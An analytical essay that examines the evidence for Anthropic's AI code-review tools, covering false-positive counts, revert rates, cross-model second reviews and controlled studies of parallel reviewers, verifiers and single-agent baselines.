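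The average of 0.5 findings for small pull requests must include those with none, because any pull request with findings has at least one. Small pull requests with findings therefore averaged about 1.6 each (0.5 divided by 0.31). If Anthropic calculated the average for large pull requests the same way, those with findings averaged about 8.9 each.

Large changes got more findings in total, but small changes got more per line. Changes of fewer than 50 lines averaged half a finding, which is more than 10 per 1,000 lines, while changes of more than 1,000 lines averaged 7.5 findings, which is fewer than 7.5 per 1,000. Large changes may contain more generated or moved code, which has few bugs. The agents may also miss more when they have more to read, although Code Review assigns more agents to large changes. If they do, that would matter for ultrareview, because Anthropic recommends it for substantial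 changes and accepts up to 8,000 lines.

These figures don't give a detection rate, because nobody counted the bugs that the agents missed. Anthropic's results are consistent with a high rate or a low one. If all the findings were real, the agents found 83% of the bugs in the average large change if it contained 9, and 25% if it contained 30.

The findings also include problems that the author of the change didn't cause. TrueNAS, an early customer, makes open-source storage software. While reviewing a change to TrueNAS's encryption code, Code Review found an older bug nearby that wiped the stored encryption keys on every sync. That bug was well worth finding, but it shows that the average of 7.5 includes more than new bugs. According to its documentation, Anthropic labels such findings "pre-existing" and minor ones "nits", but the March results don't separate them.

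The average cost is per review, and a pull request can have several reviews. If a team turns on reviews after every push and the author pushes five times, reviewing the pull request would cost $75 to $125 at the average price.

### Why an unrejected finding can still be wrong

The figure of less than 1% comes closest to a false-positive rate, and would be a very good one, but it depends on engineers telling Anthropic when a finding is wrong.

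Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain how engineers marked findings. In the current product, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic asks developers to click thumbs-down if a finding was "wrong or noisy". It counts the reactions after the pull request merges. Anthropic therefore doesn't count a bad finding as rejected if the developer ignores it or, presumably, only explains the mistake in a reply.

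Suppose Code Review reports 1,000 findings and engineers rate only 50, marking 9 as wrong. That is 0.9% of all findings, but 18% of the rated ones. The true rate could be higher or lower than 18%, because people may be more likely to rate a finding when it annoys them. Anthropic hasn't published how many findings engineers rated.

Developers can also accept a wrong finding. Suppose every part of a program treats an expiry date of 0 as long past, so parseExpiry can safely return 0 for a garbled date. An agent reports this as a bug, and the developer makes the function raise an error because that takes less time than disputing the report. Code Review's dashboard would count the comment as addressed, although there was no bug.

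Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) reports a small test of AI review on code that already worked. Imbue, an AI company, ran its own reviewer, Vet, on 15 tasks in which an agent's code had passed every test. Vet raised issues on 8 of them. Six were requests for more tests, and two were logic errors or possible failures that Imbue considered real issues or potential edge cases. When agents acted on the findings, most tasks stayed the same, but in rare cases the changes broke working code.

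Vet's figure of 8 in 15 doesn't apply to Code Review, because Code Review doesn't report missing tests by default. Code Review found two issues in the one task where Imbue describes using it, and all four setups for fixing them produced code that passed all 23 tests. With either tool, a fixer will usually act on a finding whether or not the code needs the change, so the number of findings acted on isn't the number of real bugs.

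An outside benchmark from March also suggests a higher false-positive rate. Qodo, which sells a competing reviewer, tested Code Review against two versions of its own product and reported 79% precision for all three, meaning that about one in five reported issues was wrong. Qodo had an interest in the comparison, though it had no reason to flatter a competitor. A benchmark can also count a real bug as a false positive if its creators didn't know about it.

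So Code Review's true rate of wrong findings is probably well above 1%. Still, Anthropic's figure is some evidence that obviously wrong findings are uncommon, because engineers would surely have clicked the button more often if half the findings were nonsense.

### How the Claude Code team checks its own code

In October, Anthropic published newer results that cover a whole code review process. Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). In Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily changes grew from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September.

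Suppose Claude changes parseExpiry in the Claude Code repository. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, builds the program and runs a linter to check for common mistakes. Another agent then reads the diff without seeing the conversation that led to it.

Once the pull request is open, automated checks test the code on several operating systems, and a failed check blocks the merge. Several agents review the code for bugs in parallel. Verifiers vote on each suspected bug, and the agents rank those that pass the vote by severity. A separate security review follows. The author can't merge while either review has open findings.

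A classifier then estimates the risk of the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. Changes to certain files always need a person's approval. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's response to Wang's article, lists billing, the automatic updater and the configuration of the automated checks as examples.

An approved change waits in a merge queue, where the checks run again on the latest version of the main code. Once the change is merged, a flag lets the team turn off the new behavior without releasing a new version. Anthropic's employees use it first, then customers who get the latest releases, and then everyone else. If something breaks, the team turns off the flag, fixes the bug or removes the change from the code.

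The votes may indicate how Anthropic's reviewers verify bugs, but ultrareview might not use votes at all. If it does, a majority of verifiers could approve a finding that none of them has reproduced.

The team also blocks a merge while findings are open, whereas an ultrareview only gives the developer a list. A customer who ignores half of that list can't expect the team's results, even if the agents are equally good.

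Wang says the team wants most pull requests to merge with no more than one person involved, who can be the author. It tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long the change waits for them. It also checks reverts and incidents, because a rise in them would mean the team had only moved work from reviewing code to repairing it.

### Twice as many merges, a smaller share of reverts

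From June to September, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code's codebase more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. This is better evidence than the March results because it concerns what happened after the code merged and doesn't depend on anyone clicking a button. But Wang reports only the change in the share, so the number of reverts may have gone up.

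Here is an example with invented numbers.

| | June | September |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share reverted | 5% | 3% |
| Number reverted | 50 | 60 |

The share falls by 40%, yet the team reverts ten more changes than before. If the share had fallen to 2.5%, the number of reverts would have stayed at 50. When merges double, the number of reverts rises unless the share falls by at least half. Anthropic's wording suggests a fall between 40% and 50%, since a company would probably write "by half" if the fall were that large. If so, the team reverted more changes in September than in June, because it merged more than twice as many.

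The code didn't necessarily get worse, because the team also shipped at least twice as many changes. The share that were faulty is a fairer measure of how risky each change was. But users are affected by the number of things that break, so 60 faulty changes in a month are worse for them than 50, unless the team caught most of them before release.

The share can also fall when neither the code nor the review improves. Suppose that in September the team in the example merges 1,000 changes like those it merged in June, and again reverts 50. It also merges 1,000 trivial changes, such as corrected messages, and reverts 10 of them. That makes 60 reverts in 2,000 merges, or 3%, the same as in the table. A team may well merge more small changes when agents make pull requests easier to open.

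The reverted share also depends on how the team handles faulty changes. A change doesn't count as reverted if an engineer fixes it with another change or turns off its feature flag. As the team gets better at either, the share falls, even if just as many bugs reach the main code. Timing matters too. When the article came out on October 15, the team had had at least three and a half months to find faults in the June changes, but only two to six weeks for the September ones. Unless the team counted reverts within a fixed period after each merge, this difference alone would make September look better.

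Even if changes did become safer, the improvement can't be credited to the review fleet alone. Every change also goes through tests, a security review, sometimes human approval, and the merge queue. Claude may also have become better at writing code in those months, leaving fewer bugs for the fleet to find.

The tests alone could explain much of the improvement. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test. An end-to-end test runs the program as a user would. A property test checks that a rule holds for many different inputs, such as the rule that a garbled date never produces a valid login. A differential test compares the results of two versions of the code. A good property test would catch the worst version of the parseExpiry bug before any reviewer agent saw it.

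Anthropic could measure what the fleet adds by turning it off for a random sample of low-risk changes, then comparing how often it had to revert or repair those changes and similar ones the fleet reviewed. Its current method is less direct. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case for its reviewer, and keeps a change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model only if it raises the score. That score is close to a detection rate, though paddo doesn't report any values. It would probably be lower than the rate for ordinary bugs, because the test cases are bugs that got past the team's earlier checks.

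### What other companies' models found

The developer who writes as paddo agrees with most of the team's process but objects that every reviewer is Claude. If Claude tends to overlook a certain kind of bug, five Claude agents may all overlook it, and then a vote among them won't catch it.

In paddo's process, Claude reviews a change first, and then a model from another company reviews it through OpenAI's Codex, xAI's Grok or Google's Gemini. Claude checks the new findings against the code and discards the ones it considers false. In the logs from September 20 to October 27, 2026, paddo found 597 reports from these other models. In 51 cases, Claude had already reviewed the same change.

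| Result | Count |
|---|---|
| Reviews by another model after a Claude review | 51 |
| Reviews that found at least one bug Claude then confirmed | 45 |
| Reviews that found at least one serious bug | 29 |
| Serious bugs in total | 44, in about 10 changes |
| Findings that Claude discarded as wrong | About 1 in 4 |

Some of these bugs could have done serious damage. One made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out, and Codex and Grok found it independently. Another let a user read other users' files by disguising the slashes in a file path.

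The 29 out of 51 with a serious bug that Claude missed are reviews, not changes, and the serious bugs were in only about ten changes. One large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Without it, 17 remain out of at most 39, which is still 44% or more, though from even fewer changes. These figures describe a few troublesome changes, so we can't use them to estimate how often Claude misses serious bugs in ordinary code.

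paddo is open about several other problems. Claude ran at medium effort. The developer sometimes changed the code between the two reviews, so some of the bugs were new, not missed. A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and the developer checked only a sample of them. The large pull request went through round after round of review, and the fixes from one round may have caused some of the bugs in the next.

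Claude also decided which findings were real, and nobody else checked its verdicts. If it missed a bug because of a blind spot, it might have rejected a correct finding about that bug for the same reason. It might also have confirmed some false findings because another model argued for them well.

The comparison also lacks a control. A second review is likely to find something new even if the same model does it, because a model's output varies between runs. To show that a different company's model helps, the developer would have needed to run Claude on the same changes again and count what it found. The log is therefore better evidence for doing a second review than for using another company's model to do it.

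paddo supports the claim about blind spots with a separate benchmark that replays real changes from a large codebase. Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in four runs at four levels of effort, a mistake that Claude Sonnet never made in 80 runs. On one change, every model failed. The models were writing code rather than reviewing it, and the developer chose which cases to describe, so controlled studies of errors that models share are a better guide.

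The team's process partly answers the objection. Tests and staged releases don't depend on a model's opinion, but if Claude treats 0 as the right result when parseExpiry gets a garbled date, it may also write a test that checks for 0. The incident cases should expose a blind spot, but only after a bug has reached someone. Adding another company's model costs little and seems to me a sensible precaution, provided someone checks its findings, since about a quarter of them were wrong.

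None of the 51 Claude reviews was an ultrareview, as far as paddo's description shows. Ultrareview's parallel agents might have caught some of the 44 serious bugs. But the objection about shared blind spots also applies to ultrareview if its agents are all Claude models, which seems likely, though Anthropic doesn't name the models.

### Objections from practitioners

Other objections to the team's process concern how well people still understand the code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) highlights the claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase in mind. claudenews's commentary on that report, *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (2026), accepts that many teams manage with partial understanding but doubts that this is enough for everyone.

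According to claudenews, Anthropic's answer is that Claude can explain any part of the code when someone needs it. Wang also argues that whether a person read the code is an "imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong, and that the team should ask which check is most likely to catch a given problem. That is a good argument about finding bugs, but it is less convincing about understanding the code, because an engineer who asks how parseExpiry works gets the explanation from the same model that wrote the code. claudenews cites a case in which a model gave a neat but wrong answer about closing a user's issue, and the error affected users.

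Reviews can also go on too long. InfoQ reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. At Code Review's average price, 50 rounds would cost $750 to $1,250. claudenews says this looks like a system that keeps returning to old problems.

According to paddo, Anthropic's team now stops the reviewer after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. Customers can set a similar limit in REVIEW.md. Anthropic suggests a rule that suppresses new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone". The value of reviewing old code is harder to judge, because the TrueNAS bug was also in old code and Anthropic presented it as a success. Labeling such findings as pre-existing lets the author leave them for later, but finding them still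 takes time and money.

claudenews is also concerned that a small change to fragile old code may look safer than it is to the classifier, which sets the level of approval based on what is in the change, not who wrote it. The one-line change that almost broke authentication at Anthropic shows this danger, though a classifier that recognizes login code might have caught it.

As safeguards, the team requires a person to review certain files, never counts an agent's approval as a person's, and monitors reverts and incidents. The first two safeguards work only where someone has anticipated the risk. Monitoring reverts is better at detecting a general decline than a rare mistake. If the classifier wrongly lets through three dangerous changes in 2,000, the share of changes reverted rises by at most 0.15 percentage points. Nobody would notice that increase, even if one of the three changes caused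 a serious outage.

### Tests of ultrareview itself

Nobody who has tested ultrareview seems to have published counts of both its correct and its false findings. The Hacker News commenter who used up three free runs didn't report how many of the findings were correct.

*A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) recommends that developers run the local /code-review a few times to learn what it catches and what it gets wrong. At low effort, it reports only its highest-confidence findings, while higher effort adds less certain ones, so developers who want to catch more bugs must accept more false positives. Ultrareview's separate verification is supposed to reduce this trade-off, but without published rates, a team has to test it to find out whether it does.

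A team can test the review on a past bug that reached users. It can make a branch that ends with the change that introduced the bug, and use the commit just before that change as the base. If the agents report the bug, the review would probably have helped. The team should also check every other finding, because a reviewer that reports fifty problems is more likely to include the known one.

The team has to run the test in a copy of the repository whose history stops at the faulty change. Otherwise, Claude Code may upload the history of every branch, including the later fix, and an agent could find the answer there.

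Three free runs, each on one past bug, are too few to measure a detection rate, because a fleet that finds only half of such bugs would still catch all three about one time in eight. Testing twenty past bugs would usually distinguish a fleet that finds half of them from one that finds 80%. Running the local review on the same twenty would also show how much the paid review adds.

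## What controlled experiments say about parallel reviewers

Researchers have given several review systems the same code changes, often hundreds of them, in which people had already identified bugs or other problems, and counted how many each system reported. A team could run a smaller version of this test on its own past bugs. None of the experiments below appears to have tested ultrareview, so how far their results apply to it depends on how closely the tested systems resemble it.

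A single AI reviewer usually misses many issues. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into executable tests. Claude Code, Codex, Devin Review and PR-Agent identified only about 40% of the issues. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the best of nine agents found about a third of known defects. More reviewers could therefore help a lot if they find different bugs.

### Why five reviewers may find less than expected

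Suppose five reviewers each have a 0.3 probability of finding a bug, independently of one another. All five miss it with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so at least one finds it with probability of about 0.83.

Five copies of the same model are unlikely to be that independent. Suppose instead that the model can't find half of all bugs, and each reviewer finds any other bug with probability 0.6. One reviewer still finds 30% of all bugs on average. Five reviewers together find 99% of the bugs the model can find, which is just under 50% of all bugs, and a sixth would add almost nothing.

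So one reviewer's detection rate doesn't determine the fleet's. Adding reviewers also raises the chance of a false positive. If each of five independent reviewers has a 10% chance of objecting to a correct piece of code, the chance that at least one objects is 41%.

In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) measured how much repeated reviews overlap. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions, and Dong selected 110 that passed the tests shown to the model but failed hidden ones, along with 150 correct functions. GPT-5.6 Terra then read each function eight times. One reading caught 10.7% of the faulty functions on average, and all eight together caught 30.0%, compared with about 60% if the readings had been independent. The eight readings also flagged 16.0% of the correct functions.

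After 20 readings by models from three families, 57 of the 110 faulty functions were still undetected. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written specification didn't settle what the function should do. This is like reviewing parseExpiry when nobody has decided how the program should treat a garbled date, which another reviewer can't decide either. But some of the 57 were only hard to spot, because after 40 readings by models from six families, 32 were still undetected.

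Unlike Dong's reviewers, Ultrareview's agents can search the repository for code that uses the function, so fewer bugs may be invisible to them. I still expect the findings of copies of one model to overlap heavily, because they also do when the copies review whole pull requests.

### Merging reviews of whole pull requests

*SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested merged reviews on 1,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. Half contained problems that human reviewers had asked the author to fix, and half had no known problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each pull request up to ten times, then another call to the model merged the reports and tried to discard mistakes.

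A single review found 13.9% of the known problems, and ten merged reviews found 30.4%. Precision, the share of reported problems that matched a known one, stayed near 17%. The set had about 950 known problems, so merging ten reviews raised the number found from roughly 130 to 290 and the number of unmatched reports from roughly 650 to 1,400.

Some unmatched reports may have been real problems that the human reviewers missed. Only about a third of the known problems concerned what the code did, and the others were mostly about how easy it would be to maintain the code, which ultrareview isn't meant to focus on. But the experiment shows that merging can more than double what a weak reviewer finds without making its reports more reliable.

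Most of the benefit came from the first five reviews. Five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly better overall than one review by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and cost about a third less. Merging was worth the money for this model, but the model dates from 2025 and missed most problems on its own.

A newer experiment is closer to ultrareview. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source repositories. Each pull request contained a bug that people had later confirmed and fixed. In half the tasks, a human reviewer had caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half, someone had found it afterwards. The agents could explore the repository and run code in a sandbox. A bug counted as found if it was among the review's first five findings.

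The researchers tried several arrangements with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Arrangement | Found, of bugs caught before the merge | Found, of bugs caught after the merge | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews, merged | 68.0% | 53.6% | $6.31 |
| Five reviews, merged | 70.4% | 53.6% | $9.77 |
| Three reviews by different models, merged | 66.8% | 52.8% | $6.24 |
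| A lead agent with subagents | 61.9% | 55.0% | $6.44 |
| One review with a more thorough prompt | 71.3% | 54.0% | $1.59 |

Five reviews found about 5 percentage points more of the bugs than one review did, at 5.5 times the cost. If the five reviews had been independent, they would have found over 99% of the bugs in the first column. The merging agent may have dropped some correct findings, but the reviews evidently missed many of the same bugs.

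The result in the last row most weakens the case for parallel reviewers. When the researchers asked a single agent to report more of what it found and rank the findings by severity, its review did at least as well as five merged reviews and cost less than the original single review.

The thorough prompt helped much less with a stronger model. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% and 64.2% with the ordinary prompt, and 79.9% and 62.4% with the thorough one. A single ordinary review by Opus 5 cost about $2.97 and beat five merged reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol for less than a third of the price. The researchers didn't report merged reviews by Opus 5, so their results don't show how much combining reviews from several strong Claude agents would help.

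In one comparison, Opus 5 started about nine subagents per review when it ran in Claude Code, and none when it ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line program. The Claude Code reviews cost much more and found fewer bugs. The two programs differ in other ways, including their review prompts, so the subagents may not have caused the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that more agents find more bugs.

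Yang and colleagues also examined where reviews failed. Across six leading models, agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56.2%. Only dividing the files among agents would address few of these failures, since the agents rarely missed the right file. They needed to understand the code differently once they had opened it, which supports giving reviewers different instructions more than running identical copies.

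I take this as evidence that ultrareview would give a modest gain over one review by the same model, perhaps several percentage points. The March client uses five agents by default, the same number as in the largest merged set in this experiment. But ultrareview has its own prompts and a separate verification step, and its developers may have found a better way to divide the work.

### Reviewers that share mistakes

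Every model approved a faulty condition in one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, which came from the browser-testing project Selenium. The models relied on a code comment and the pull request description, which both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and five more reviewers would probably have made the same mistake.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that such agreement is common. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The models agreed more often if they came from the same developer or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

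This should make a second company's model a more useful reviewer than another copy of the first, as paddo's log of second reviews seemed to show. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) includes the control that log lacked, a second review by the same model. Two reviews by the same model found 64 of 150 known errors (42.7%), while one review from each of two different models found 85 (56.7%). Both pairs used two reviews, so looking twice can't explain the extra 21 errors.

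That was the best result for each kind of pair. Across repeated runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and same-model pairs found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Even the mixed pairs found fewer errors than two independent reviewers with the same individual rates would have.

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, however, three reviews by different models found slightly fewer bugs than three by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mixing models probably helps only when the second model is about as good as the first, or good at something different. Ultrareview's agents are probably all Claude models, so a developer who wants to try a mixed review will have to arrange it separately.

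### What a verifier removes

A fleet produces more suspected bugs, both real and false, so ultrareview depends heavily on its verification step. If the agents suspect 100 bugs, of which 20 are real, and a verifier passes 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones, 18 real bugs and 8 false ones remain. This raises precision from 20% to 69% but discards two real bugs.

The same verifier does worse when real bugs are rarer. If only 5 of the 100 are real, it keeps 4.5 real bugs and 9.5 false ones on average, so most of what the developer reads is still wrong.

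Adding a second verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes.

| Findings kept | Real bugs | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before verification | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One verifier approves | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Two independent verifiers both approve | 16.2 | 0.8 | 95% |
| Two verifiers with identical mistakes both approve | 18 | 8 | 69% |

Copies of the same model fall somewhere between the last two rows. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) gives some idea of where. Reviewers had to tell code changes that passed a stored set of tests from changes that failed. The researchers combined the reviewers' judgments by voting, averaging and several more elaborate methods. The best combination was right 74.5% of the time and the best single reviewer 73.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is a reason to doubt that a vote among verifiers adds much, though these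 reviewers couldn't use tools and ultrareview's agents can.

What a verifier has already read also matters. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model reviewed its work in the session that had produced it, and 26.2% of its findings were correct. After a second review in the same session, precision fell to 21.0%, and the share of known errors found fell from 28.3% to 22.7%. A review in a new session had a higher precision, 31.5%, and found 27.1% of the errors. Ultrareview's agents also seem to start without the earlier conversation, but its verifiers may lose some of the advantage if they see the reviewers' arguments.

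A verifier can look accurate while discarding real bugs. Companies use AI models to filter warnings from static analyzers, programs that look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the best filter correctly classified 93% to 94% of warnings at a large company. But its recall, the share of real bugs it kept, was below the 90% the company wanted, so the researchers recommended some manual checking.

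The two figures are compatible because most warnings are false. If 20 of 100 warnings are real, a filter that makes 6 mistakes is 94% accurate, but all 6 mistakes could be discarding real bugs, which would be 30% of the real bugs. Anthropic would need to publish both how many false findings its verifiers remove and how many real ones they discard before anyone could judge the trade-off.

### A failing test and a second opinion

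Suppose a reviewer suspects that `parseExpiry` gives permanent access to a user with a garbled date. A second model might read the code and agree, or an agent could write a test that creates such a user and tries to log in a year later. If the login succeeds, the test has shown what the program does, and the developer can run it too.

*Refute-or-Promote* (2026) gives a striking example of why it helps to run the code. More than 80 agents, some told to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a report of a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn about encrypted messages from how the program handled malformed ones. A single test showed that it didn't exist. If the agents' errors had been even slightly independent, at least one agent would very likely have objected.

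Tests can be wrong too. If the team intends 0 to mean "long expired", a test that requires parseExpiry to raise an error will fail on correct code. The login test is better because it checks for the harm directly. A verifier that requires a failing test would also discard real bugs it can't reproduce.

Dong's separate experiment on scientific reports shows that automatic checks and model opinions miss different errors. A program checked whether each number in a report matched the results file and the log it came from. It caught all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which someone had put the same false result in all three places, because it didn't test whether matching numbers were plausible. An AI reviewer flagged 23 of those 25, 21 of them for a sound reason.

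Agents don't often run code unless required to. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, agents ran tests, builds or scripts in only 8% of their turns. Running code could be decisive, though. In one review, Claude Opus 5 installed the .NET development kit and built a small program to prove that a needed library file was missing from the finished software.

If ultrareview's verifiers run the code whenever they can, the OpenSSL case suggests they would catch false positives that models giving only their opinions would miss, however many were consulted. If the verifiers mostly read the code, the experiments on voting and shared errors are a better guide, and their results are much less encouraging.

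### One agent with the same budget

A fleet uses more computing than one agent, so even a clear gain doesn't show that dividing the work helped. One agent might have done as well with more time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes crediting a group of agents with a gain only if it beats a single-agent system that used at least as much computing.

In experiments by Choi and colleagues, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzes, one model answering once was right 67.0% of the time on average, and five agents that debated their answers reached 71.5%. A majority vote over the five agents' answers before the debate reached 74.7%. Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but about 3 points lower than the vote. Across nine published studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that groups of agents scored 4.2 points lower on average than single models that could sample several answers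 or had a matching budget.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on code with matched budgets covered here. The researchers ran 260 combinations of model, task and agent arrangement, and gave single agents more steps so that their budgets matched those of the groups. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real reported bugs, single agents solved 52.2% of tasks, agents under a coordinator solved 50.6%, and agents working separately solved 44.4%. Each combination covered only 20 of these tasks, so the 1.6-point gap between single and coordinated agents could easily be chance.

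On financial analysis, by contrast, coordinated groups scored 63.1% and single agents 34.9%, because agents could research regulation, company filings and operations separately before one of them combined the results. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

Code review probably falls between these two tasks. Five agents can't easily write one fix together, but they can look separately for security, performance and logic bugs, and lists of bugs are much easier to combine than edits. The 45% threshold is less favorable to ultrareview, because the strongest single reviewers in Yang and colleagues' experiment were already well above it. But that threshold was estimated from older models doing other tasks, so it is weak evidence about parallel reviewers in late 2026.

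*When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) tested code review directly, on 328 Java changes. It compared 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of quality, with a single prompt containing all 18 sets of instructions. Both systems used GPT-4o-mini. AI judges rated 55.8% of the single prompt's reviews fully accurate, compared with 48.6% for the 18 agents. The single prompt used 1,610 tokens per review and the agents used 47,222, about 29 times as many. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, this result counts strongly against the 18 agents, because they were less accurate despite using far more tokens.

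A second comparison had a less one-sided result. It used agents with tools for tasks such as predicting defects and finding related code. The judges rated 74.9% of the group's reviews fully accurate, compared with 63.6% of the single agent's, but the group used nearly ten times as many tokens and more of its reviews failed to request a useful change. I'd give this experiment less weight than the one by Yang and colleagues because it used GPT-4o-mini, which is far weaker than current models, and because the judges rated the quality of comments without counting missed bugs.

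Results with newer models seem broadly similar. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) tested agents on building whole repositories. Parallel subagents produced a small gain at several times the cost, and a single agent usually did as well or better for the same money. With GPT-6.1 Sol, however, the subagents sometimes overtook the single agent late in long runs.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason for these results. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a group of agents makes from *C*. Information theory guarantees that

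I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarizing *C* can lose information about the answer but can't create any. In tests on questions that require several facts, single agents generally matched or beat five kinds of group when each had the same number of tokens for thinking. The exception was a budget so small that no system could reason usefully.

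The guarantee assumes that the single agent makes full use of what it can see, and that the group has no other source of information. Models often overlook details in a long text, so a group can do better if each agent reads a shorter part carefully. Agents that run different tests can also learn things that weren't in the original code.

Ultrareview therefore has the best chance of beating one agent on the same budget when the diff is large. Yang and colleagues found that agents were much less likely to detect bugs in larger changes. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the best single reviewer found 38% of the known problems in pull requests with one problem, but only 9% in those with five or more. The typical change in both experiments was under 200 lines, whereas ultrareview accepts up to 8,000. A fleet could be considerably more useful at that size, especially if its agents divide the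 diff, but the changes in these experiments were too small to show it.
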